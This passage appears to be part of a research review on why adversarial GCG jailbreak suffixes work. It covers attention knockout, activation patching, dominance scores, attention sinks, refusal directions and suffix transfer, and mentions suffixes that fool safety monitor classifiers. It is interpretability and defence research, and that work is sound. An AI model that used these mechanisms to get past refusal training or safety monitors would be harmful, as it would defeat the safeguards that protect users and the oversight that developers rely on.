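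Some attacks still worked when the opening was supplied. The opening may have been enough in those cases, or the rest of the reply may have depended directly on the suffix. Blocking that direct route as well would distinguish between these explanations.

Knockout also increases attention to the tokens that aren't blocked, a side effect similar to the problem of choosing a replacement for a deleted token. Suppose a template token gives 60% of its attention to the suffix, 25% to the request and 15% to everything else. Blocking the suffix raises the request's share to 62.5%, because the remaining weights must again add up to 1. Either the loss of the suffix or the added attention to the request could bring back a refusal. An experimenter can check this by setting the suffix weights to zero after attention scores are converted to weights and leaving the other weights unchanged, although the template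 token then takes in less information overall than it normally would.

### Copying activations from a successful attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to test how much the route can achieve by itself, since knockout only shows what happens without it. They formed 300 pairs of one successful and one failed attack. For each pair, they ran the model on the successful attack and stored its activations at the template tokens. Then they ran it on the failed attack, replaced its activations at those tokens with the stored ones, and let it write a reply. Most of the failed attacks now succeeded.

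Knockout tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the attack fails when the component is removed from a successful run and everything else stays the same. Patching tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that the attack succeeds when the component is added to a failed run with nothing else changed. Both results depend on what else is present in the run, just as a token's contribution depends on which other tokens are present.

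Knockout and patching correspond to two of the token scores defined earlier. Knockout is like a leave-one-out score because it removes the route from a complete attack. Patching is more like adding one token to a suffix that does not work. These two scores can disagree, as they did for token C in the three-token example. The route to the template scores high on both tests, so the evidence doesn't suggest that another route can replace it or that it needs much help from other routes.

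Part of a patching result is also guaranteed. If an experimenter copied every activation at the last template token, the model would have to predict the same first word as in the successful attack. The later words are more informative, because the model generates them while still attending to the failed prompt, and the judge grades the whole reply. A failed attack may also have been close to succeeding, in which case a small change would be enough to restore it and the experiment would overstate the effect of the patched activations. Sorting the failed attacks by how likely the model was to comply before the patch would show how much this matters.

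With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the share of attacks restored is at most about six percentage points, so sample size is not a serious concern.

### How the dominance score works

Knockout and patching show that the route matters, but they don't measure how much a particular attack uses it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore defined a dominance score, which measures the share of an attention layer's output at one position that comes from a given set of tokens.

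The score starts from the fact that the output of an attention layer is a sum. An attention layer contains several heads, which are copies of the mechanism that run in parallel with different learned weights. Let $x_j$ be the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. Head $h$ multiplies it by two learned matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, and scales the result by the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$. The output at position $i$ adds these vectors up over all heads and all positions up to $i$:

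$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{j \to i}, \qquad c_{j \to i} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j.$$

The vector $c_{j \to i}$ is everything that position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in that layer. To turn it into a share, take the part of the contribution that points in the same direction as the total output, and divide by the length of the output. For a set of tokens $T$, this gives

$$D_T(i) = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in T} c_{j \to i}\big) \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}.$$

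If $T$ includes every position, the sum in the numerator is $o_i$ and the score is 1. Therefore, if the positions are split into separate groups, such as the system prompt, the request, the suffix and the template, the groups' scores add up to 1.

The table shows an invented example in which each vector has only two numbers. The output is $(5, 2)$, the sum of the three contributions, and its squared length is 29. The suffix's dominance score is $(4 \times 5 - 1 \times 2)/29$, or 0.62. The last column shows the scores after an experimenter shrinks the suffix's contribution to a tenth of its size.

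| Source | Contribution | Dominance score | Score with the suffix at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 2) | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Suffix | (4, −1) | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Everything else | (0, 1) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The request contributes the same amount in both columns, but its dominance score more than doubles when the suffix shrinks, because the score is relative. A suffix can therefore lower the request's score without changing the request's contribution.

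Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure because they don't reflect the vectors they multiply. A token that receives half of the attention but sends a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.05 to the output, while a token with a tenth of the attention and a vector of length 3 adds 0.3. The dominance score includes both factors. It also doesn't rely on the linear approximation that makes token gradients unreliable, since the layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

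### Could the score rank single tokens?

The formula does not require $T$ to be a whole suffix. Applied to one token at a time, it would give each suffix token a score, and these scores would add up to the suffix's score. Ben-Tov and colleagues report dominance only for whole spans of the prompt, and there are reasons to be careful about extending the measure to single tokens.

Scores for single tokens can be negative or greater than 1. Suppose the suffix in the example above has two tokens, which contribute $(5, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Their scores are 0.93 and −0.31, which add up to 0.62. The negative score means the second token's contribution points against the layer's total output. It does not mean the token works against the attack, because the score measures only the token's share of the layer's output, not its effect on the reply.

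A more basic problem is that a position deep in the network no longer represents only its own token. By the middle layers, the vector at the fifteenth suffix token can contain information from the 14 suffix tokens before it. If information from an important early token has moved to a later position, the template's attention to that position is credited to the later token. The early token's dominance score in a later layer would then not show the importance that deleting it would reveal.

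The same mixing affects scores for whole spans, but only in one direction, because suffix tokens can attend to the request and not the reverse. Some of what the template tokens receive from the suffix positions may therefore be information about the request, so a high dominance score for the suffix doesn't show that this information has been lost. This may help explain how a model can answer a harmful request in detail even when the template tokens receive most of their input from the suffix. Reply tokens can also attend to the request directly.

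### Dominance and universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of other kinds of suffix. Because the scores add up to 1, this leaves much less for the rest of the prompt. For example, if an ordinary suffix supplied 40% of what a template token takes in, a GCG suffix would supply over 60%, and the share from the rest of the prompt would fall from 60% to under 40%.

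The comparison shows that GCG suffixes are unusual, but not that their dominance makes them work. They differ from ordinary text in many ways, some of which could raise the dominance score without helping the attack. Comparing GCG suffixes with one another is a better test because they all come from the same kind of search.

Among the GCG suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to be more universal. The correlation was 0.55 (interval 0.47 to 0.62) at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. This corresponds to about 30% of the variation in universality, leaving most of it unexplained. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the suffix with the higher dominance score would be the more universal one in about 69% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

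If the interval is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 300 to 400 independent suffixes would give. With 1,200 independent suffixes, it would be narrower, from roughly 0.51 to 0.59. The wider interval is more believable because the sample was drawn from 300 searches.

Some of the correlation could reflect how far each search had got, because the data include suffixes from intermediate steps. Early in a search, a suffix is still mostly arbitrary text and probably has low dominance and low universality. Both are likely to rise as the search proceeds, even if neither causes the other. Calculating the correlation for finished suffixes alone would remove this influence.

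Dominance may make a suffix more universal because requests differ in what makes the model refuse, and those differences matter less when the suffix supplies most of what the template tokens take in. Ben-Tov and colleagues also report that the finding can be used to strengthen attacks, which is further evidence that the relationship is causal.

Dominance alone is probably not enough for a jailbreak. The GCG suffixes that made two Qwen2.5 models change the subject clearly had a strong effect on the replies but failed as jailbreaks. However, nobody measured how dominant those suffixes were.

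### Weakening the strongest contributions

If a few strong contributions from the suffix drive an attack, weakening them should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by shrinking some of the vectors that the user's message contributes to the template tokens while the model processes the prompt. They shrank only the 1% with the highest attention weights.

One percent is still a fair number of vectors. Gemma2-2B has eight heads in each of its 26 layers. If a message has 32 tokens and the template has five, there are 33,280 separate vectors, and 1% of them is about 333.

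The intervention cut the attack success rate from 60% on each of three models to 9%, 16% and 24%, so it stopped about 85%, 73% and 60% of the attacks that had worked. The models' scores on tests of general usefulness fell by about two percentage points or less.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set the starting rate of 60% by choosing the mix of suffixes and requests in the sample, which is why it is the same for three models with very different resistance to the attack. It therefore doesn't estimate how often GCG succeeds, and the proportion of attacks stopped is more meaningful than the final success rate. That proportion also depends on the mix, because attacks that barely work are presumably easier to stop than strong ones.

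The test has an advantage over knockout as evidence about how suffixes work, because it changes only a small part of the model's calculation and leaves the suffix some influence on the template. It also selects contributions by their attention weight, without using information about which tokens form the suffix. If the strongest contributions had come mostly from the request, weakening them would more likely have reduced refusals.

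Weakening the top 1% of contributions would also reduce attack success if it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer anything. The drop of two points or less on ordinary tasks serves as an indirect control that rules this out. It also suggests that ordinary replies depend much less on these few contributions than jailbreaks do.

Token Highlighter, the gradient-based defence by Hu and colleagues, lowered Vicuna's score on ordinary instructions by more than seven points. Ben-Tov and colleagues used different models, suffixes and usefulness tests, so the figures can't show which defence is better. But Token Highlighter shrinks a token's embedding, which weakens its influence on every later position, while Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened only what reached the template. The smaller side effects of their defence would be expected if the suffix acts mainly through the template.

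The test used existing suffixes, so its success rates are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who runs a new search on the defended model. This limitation is serious if the method is used as a defence, but much less serious if it is used to explain the suffixes in the sample.

### How far the explanation reaches

Most of the analysis concerns Gemma2-2B, a small model. The suppression test gives some reason to think the same route matters in other model families, but the correlation of 0.55 comes from one layer of one model. Larger models have more layers and heads, and their developers may have trained them to refuse in other ways. Plain GCG also seldom succeeds on many newer models, so it would be harder to collect enough successful suffixes to repeat the work.

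All the suffixes came from GCG and similar searches. A readable jailbreak that wraps a request in fiction may change how the model interprets the request without supplying an unusually large share of the information that reaches the template tokens. GCG attacks may not always need a large share of the attention either. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed the adversarial tokens before the request and found that attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request, even though the attacks succeeded. That study measured attention from the target opening rather than from the template tokens, so it doesn't contradict the knockout results.

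The dominance score also measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so two suffixes with the same score could send the template very different information. One might weaken the activations that lead to refusal, including those along the refusal direction, while the other might only change the style of the reply. Patching is better here because it copies the activations themselves, so researchers can see how their content affects the model's behavior.

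Finally, the score covers only the output of the attention layers. The MLP layers then transform that output, and their response isn't proportional to its size. Suppose an MLP neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1.0, and the request alone brings that input to 0.95. A suffix contribution of 0.1 would activate the neuron, despite being less than a tenth of the total input. A contribution of 1.0 would not activate a second neuron that also starts at 0.95 but has a threshold of 5. Dominance could therefore be a good guide to which suffixes are strong on average but still miss the contribution that decides a particular reply.

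Another account, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, attributes much of the effect to particular suffix tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. Scores for whole spans can't be used to test that claim, because a suffix's dominance score of 0.6 could come almost entirely from two tokens or in small amounts from each of 20.

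## Differences between tokens inside the suffix

### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. The usual example is the first token of the input, whatever it is. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks across models that write text from left to right, including small ones. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads in Llama and similar models. Punctuation marks and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks.

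A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sinks can be necessary even when they carry no useful content. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes models that produced gibberish once the oldest tokens of a long conversation were removed. Always keeping the first four tokens solved the problem.

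The survey gives a formal test. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to token $j$ in an input of $L$ tokens, then token $j$ is a sink when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{ij} > \tau \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of this sum over all tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold. Since each position's weights add up to 1, $\mu$ is always exactly 1, and the sum can never exceed $L$. With a threshold of 1,000, a value the survey mentions, no token in a 60-token prompt could qualify. The test also favours early tokens in a chat model. The first token can receive attention from all 60 positions, but the fiftieth can receive it only from itself and the ten after it. A study of suffixes therefore needs a lower threshold, and it should average only over the positions that can attend to the token.

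*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. Both figures are maximum relative changes, so the typical effect could be much smaller. A 276% increase would turn a 10% success rate into 37.6%, and an 84% reduction would turn 50% into 8%. Because success can't exceed 100%, the attack with the 276% increase must have started at 26.6% or lower.

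The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength controls whether the model refuses. The sinks shift the activations along this direction, and the shifts add up across layers, weakening the signal to refuse.

Changing the sinks' influence is an intervention, so the results are evidence that the sinks affect the outcome. Showing that they matter more than their neighbours requires a control that scales the same number of other suffix tokens by the same factor. Weakening a sink might also reduce the attack's success by disrupting the model in general, since the attack fails if the model writes gibberish. The increase in success is harder to explain by general disruption, at least if a judge requires a usable answer.

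### Taking attention and passing on content

A sink's attention weight is only part of what it contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, used the same calculation as the dominance score, but for one token in one head, and split the result into three factors:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j).$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that a head would output if it attended only to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$. The cosine is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions.

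A test of the measure on four language models used maths problems and educational web pages. It set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Including vector length helped, and the full contribution weights did best at every removal rate. The test left out the sinks because removing them does disproportionate damage. It also used ordinary text, so it supports the general case against attention weights but not any particular ranking of suffix tokens.

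Sinks are difficult to score because they can affect the output both by adding their own vector and by taking attention from other tokens. Suppose a sink gets 70% of a head's attention and its vector is $(-0.5, 0)$, while the rest of the prompt gets 30% and has the vector $(4, 1)$. The output is $(0.85, 0.3)$, and the contribution weights are −0.37 for the sink and 1.37 for the rest. If the sink were absent and the rest of the prompt got all the attention, the output would be $(4, 1)$, more than four times as long. The sink matters mainly because of the attention it takes. Its contribution weight misses this effect because it measures only the content the sink passes on. Its attention weight captures the effect but ignores that content.

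Cunningham and Muça Cirone found something similar in real models, where the vectors of sinks tend to point against those of other tokens and suppress information. A sink in a jailbreak suffix could therefore weaken refusal by passing on content that opposes it, or by reducing the template tokens' attention to the harmful request. Setting the sink's vector to zero while leaving all the attention weights unchanged would help distinguish these explanations. If the attack still worked, the reduced attention would be enough to explain its success.

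### The same tokens in different attention heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, calculated token scores separately for each attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how much each head adds to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction, and then divided that amount among the tokens of the prompt:

$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{p_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

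$A_k$ is the attention that token $k$ receives from the final position, and $p_k$ is the projection of its vector in that head onto the refusal direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $p_k$ are computed on harmless prompts.

Successful attacks lowered the refusal signal in one group of heads, concentrated in layers 0 to 3, and raised it in another, mostly in layers 5 to 12. The tokens of the harmful request contributed little to either group, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The tokens the attack added had a median total of about −1.5 in the early heads and +1.5 in the later ones. A suffix token's score, summed over all heads, could therefore be near zero even though the token has strong effects in both directions.

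The opposite signs are partly a product of the method, because Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether attacks lowered or raised their signal. The more informative result is that the added tokens account for the change. But a token can score negative without passing on anything that opposes refusal. For example, an attention sink with no content could have a projection of zero and receive 60% of the attention. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, it would score $0.6 \times (0 - 1)/0.4$, or −1.5.

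The scores also combine GCG suffixes with readable jailbreaks, and they cover the attack text as a whole. The formula could be applied to single suffix tokens. It would be best to try this on the early heads, because a position in the first few layers still mostly represents its own token.

When Yin and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from eight of the early heads, Llama-3 answered 95% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Doing the same to 21 random heads raised the rate only to 4%. This intervention is good evidence that the heads matter, but the token scores still only divide up an observed signal.

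### Neurons that respond before attention moves the signal

Attention can only pass on what is already present at a position, and the MLP layers help determine that. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* studied this earlier stage in four fairly small text classifiers from the BERT family. The paper used activation patching and its gradient-based estimate to find the components through which GCG suffixes fool the classifiers. In all four, the adversarial signal first forms in neurons of the early MLP layers at the suffix positions, then reaches the other positions through the attention keys of the suffix tokens.

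A token's key is the vector that determines how much attention the token attracts, and a separate vector carries the information it passes on. The neurons may therefore work partly by making suffix positions attract more attention. If this also happens in chat models, the neuron and sink accounts would describe successive steps of one process, in which the MLP layers produce the keys that turn certain suffix tokens into sinks. No experiment has yet connected the two accounts.

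Independently optimised suffixes activated the same small set of neurons. Two suffixes can therefore work in the same way without sharing any tokens, a similarity that would show up in a ranking of neurons but not of tokens. The researchers also interpreted the neurons and used what they learned to write readable adversarial examples. These fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large as the classifier studied, which suggests that the neurons detect something more general than a quirk of that classifier.

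These results may not apply to chat models, and model size is only one reason. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) attacked three classifiers that flag harmful prompts, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with a new 20-token suffix for each prompt and model. The suffix only has to change the label, without overcoming refusal training or keeping the model answering for several paragraphs.

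Another difference is that each token in a BERT model can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, so a suffix can change how the model represents the harmful request. In a chat model, the request's tokens come before the suffix and cannot attend to it. Some of the routes that patching found in the classifiers may therefore not exist in a chat model, although a signal could form in early MLP neurons in either kind of model.

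*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), another patching study of classifiers, points to attention instead. It tested toxicity classifiers on a different kind of attack, BERT-Attack, which substitutes words in the text. Switching off a set of vulnerable attention heads made the classifiers more accurate on attacked text while preserving their performance on ordinary text. This is compatible with the neuron account, because the study was designed to find heads and a signal can form in a neuron before a head carries it.

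### Adversarial tokens before the request

Attention weights are convenient token scores because the model already computes them. *AttnGCG* reports that attacks tend to be less effective when the model's attention to a safety-oriented system prompt is higher. Its modified search, which manipulates attention as well as pursuing the usual target, succeeded more often. But that search also produces different tokens, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

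In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the adversarial tokens either before or after the request, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Neither position was consistently better. On Mistral-7B, prefixes succeeded 71% of the time and suffixes 94%, while on Qwen2.5-7B prefixes did better, at 60% against 45%. The differences on DeepSeek, Llama-2 and Vicuna were small enough to be due to chance.

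In successful attacks, suffixes received more attention from the target opening in the later layers. With prefixes, attention stayed mainly on the request at most layers, so an attribution based on attention would attribute the jailbreak mostly to the request, even though the model refuses the request on its own. Including the early layers, where prefixes received more attention, corrected this in some cases but not all.

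Token order is a likely explanation. Request tokens that follow a prefix can attend to it and take in information from it. When the target opening later attends to the request, it also receives some of that information, but in the attention weights this is all counted as attention to the request. Blocking attention from the request to the prefix would test this explanation. If the attacks then failed, the prefix would have been working through the request tokens.

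A string's effect also depends on whether it comes before or after the request. On Vicuna, strings optimised as prefixes worked on 83 of the 100 requests when placed before the request. Of the 17 that failed there, 16 worked when placed after it, which raised the total to 99. Any second attempt is likely to add some successes, but a gain this large suggests that a token's score depends on its position.

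### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph could in principle follow a token's influence through both attention and MLP layers. Its nodes are the model's internal features, and its edges estimate how much one feature affects another. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues built such graphs for Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026). They calculated each edge as a gradient multiplied by an activation, so the edges, like gradient times input, can be inaccurate when one feature's effect on another is not linear.

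Their experiments used 30 readable jailbreaks, such as role-play and abrupt changes of subject, rather than optimised suffixes, and paired each with a harmless prompt. Only four attacks succeeded, and the reply to one of them began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which is not clearly compliance. Success correlated with how much the strongest paths in the graph changed between the two prompts ($r = 0.46$). When the researchers switched off the three features that had increased most in each successful attack, all four attacks still worked.

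Another test on 500 pairs of unrelated prompts gave a path change of exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 successful attacks, because the paired graphs had almost no nodes in common. The method might work better on suffixes, because a request with its suffix and the same request without it would be closely matched, and the difference between their graphs would come from the suffix alone.

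### Interventions, correlations and the deletion results

The table separates what each study changed from what it only observed.

| Source | Changed by the researchers | Observed only |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* | Influence of sink tokens | Which suffix tokens become sinks |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* | Activations inside four classifiers | Recurrence of the same neurons across suffixes |
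| *Beyond Suffixes* | Position of the adversarial tokens | Attention to those tokens and to the request |
| Yin and colleagues | Refusal signal in selected heads | Contributions of tokens to each head |
| Wagle and colleagues | Three features per successful attack, without effect | Changes in paths through the graph |

The sink result is the most direct causal evidence about particular suffix tokens in language models. The neuron result is also causal, but it concerns classifiers. The attention pattern in *Beyond Suffixes* is a correlation, but it refutes the assumption that a token with little attention has little effect.

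It may seem odd that most suffix tokens cannot be deleted without breaking the attack if only a few sinks carry it. If only two tokens in a 20-token suffix mattered, deleting one at random would break the attack 10% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou found a failure rate above 70% for their gibberish prompts, although those prompts counted as successful only if they produced an exact sentence. Mask-GCG also gave low weights to punctuation, even though punctuation is a typical sink.

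Both findings could be true, because a sink near the end of the suffix contains information from the tokens before it. Deleting one of those tokens might change what the sink passes on, or stop it from attracting attention. Researchers could test this by deleting tokens that are not sinks and measuring the attention and contribution of the sinks that remain. If the attack fails but both measurements stay the same, the deleted token must have contributed to the attack in some other way.

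## What token attributions show about why safety training fails

Researchers who find out how a suffix works often draw conclusions about safety training, for example that it is too shallow or relies on too few attention heads. Their experiments usually measure only how one already trained model responds to certain prompts. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which explanation of the failure they propose and what evidence would support it.

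### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. One of the paper's attacks asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal after such an opening would be very unlike its training text.

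The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and gave harmful answers to encoded requests. Wei and colleagues think safety training probably contained no text this unnatural.

Their evidence includes an early kind of attribution, applied to phrases instead of tokens. Replacing the cheerful opening with "Hello!" stopped GPT-4 from giving the harmful answers. Another attack listed rules against apologising or using common refusal words. When those rules were reversed, no prompt in the dataset produced a harmful answer. For Base64, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply.

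These tests show which part of a prompt matters but not what training did, because Wei and colleagues could not retrain the commercial models they attacked. They used the two ideas to design new attacks, which succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tested, but ideas that help find attacks could still be wrong about why the attacks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two ideas a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

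A GCG suffix fits both explanations, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. It makes the model begin its response affirmatively, as the cheerful-opening attack does, and it looks as unnatural as Base64.

### Training that mostly changes the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of such openings alone, they gave base models, which have had no safety training, replies that already began this way and let the models continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the results harmful across 330 requests.

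| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models have evidently learned that a response that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. Safety training could therefore make a model appear safe just by making refusal openings more likely.

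To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models one position at a time. They gave both models a harmful request $x$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $y$, then measured how far their predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The KL divergence between the two models is zero when they give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. It was much higher at the first few positions than later. When the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

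Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons training could have this result. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward or penalise the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for them to penalise.

Comparing a trained model with its base model gives better evidence about training than studying the trained model alone. However, chat training also teaches a certain format and tone, which could change the first few tokens too. Making the same comparison on harmless requests would help separate these effects. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) did this for a model trained to reason about safety and found that the divergence stayed high throughout the replies on safety data and very low on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model was trained to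 assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. So safety training doesn't have to concentrate its effect on the opening.

Shallow alignment would explain why an attacker can succeed by optimising a suffix only to produce an affirmative opening. But it doesn't explain everything a suffix does. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and blocked the suffix's route to the template tokens, most attacks still failed.

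### Suppression of a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded its activations at the template tokens and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

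Each layer and template position gives a candidate for $r$, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along $r$ from the activations made the models answer harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

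They then took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each without a suffix, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the refusal direction was strongly active both without a suffix and with a random one. With the adversarial suffix, its activity fell to about the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

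The results for random suffixes are evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which any text unlike the safety training data makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Random strings are also very unlike that data, yet they left the refusal signal intact. The results are still consistent with a narrower version, in which safety training fails to generalise only to certain unusual strings.

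Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one suffix on one model. They also don't know what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B answered 79.9% of a benchmark's harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. Either other parts of the model can also produce refusals, or the method didn't capture all of the refusal signal.

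The finding describes how refusal works inside a finished model. All 13 models had a refusal direction, even though developers trained some, such as Llama-2, on preferences between replies and fine-tuned others, such as Qwen, on examples. Finding that a suffix suppresses this direction therefore doesn't identify what was wrong with the training.

### Why some suffixes work on other requests and models

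Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suppression of the refusal direction with far more suffixes. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, making 990,000 attempts per model. In a validation test, their judge model's labels matched human labels 98.65% of the time.

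Their main measurement is the suffix push, the amount by which suffix $j$ lowers the refusal signal for request $i$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot r - a_{ij} \cdot r.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at the end of the instruction without the suffix, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation with it. They also measured the signal for the request alone, $a_i \cdot r$, and how far the suffix moved the activation perpendicular to $r$. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each quantity relates to success. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

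| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal signal of the request alone | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Shift at right angles to $r$ | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen but only about 3 on Llama-3.2, where the three quantities leave most of the variation unexplained. The shift at right angles makes success more likely on two models and less likely on the other two.

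The meaning of the request matters much less. Similarity between the request a suffix was built for and the request it was tried on explained under 5% of the variation on every model. This is evidence against the idea that a suffix usually works by disguising a particular topic.

A strong link between push and success is partly expected, because the researchers chose $r$ for its control over refusal and measured the push shortly before the reply begins. A large push may therefore be little more than a sign that the model is about to comply. They also tried to influence transfer directly. When they adjusted the search to favour larger pushes, the success rate on Llama-3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell at the strongest ones. Rewording requests to change their refusal signal affected success in the expected direction, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen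 and −0.18 on Llama-3.2). These experiments support a causal role for the refusal signal, but a smaller one than the regression might suggest.

Suffixes built on Llama-3.2 transferred to Qwen better than the reverse. Push again had the largest coefficient (1.34) for transfer from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, while transfers from Qwen to Llama-3.2 were too rare to analyse. The two models may share a mechanism but not a flaw in their training. Llama-3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough to work on it may be stronger than Qwen requires.

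### Does the model still recognise the request as harmful?

A suffix could stop a model from recognising that a request is harmful, or it could stop the model from refusing a request it still recognises as harmful. In the first case, developers would need to train models to recognise harm in more kinds of text, and in the second they would need to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal.

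Arditi and colleagues note that their result contrasts with earlier work, which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, that work found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate representations, and some causal evidence suggests that they do.

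Yin and colleagues, who studied attention heads under a mix of GCG and readable jailbreaks, also found that much of the refusal signal survives. From about 10,000 attacks, they kept only those that succeeded on a request the model otherwise refused, 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. In the middle layers, the heads' refusal signals under attack were on average 56% as strong as for plain harmful requests on Llama-2, and 72% as strong on Llama-3. However, they averaged absolute values, which count signals against refusal the same as signals for it, so some of the surviving signal could have helped the attack.

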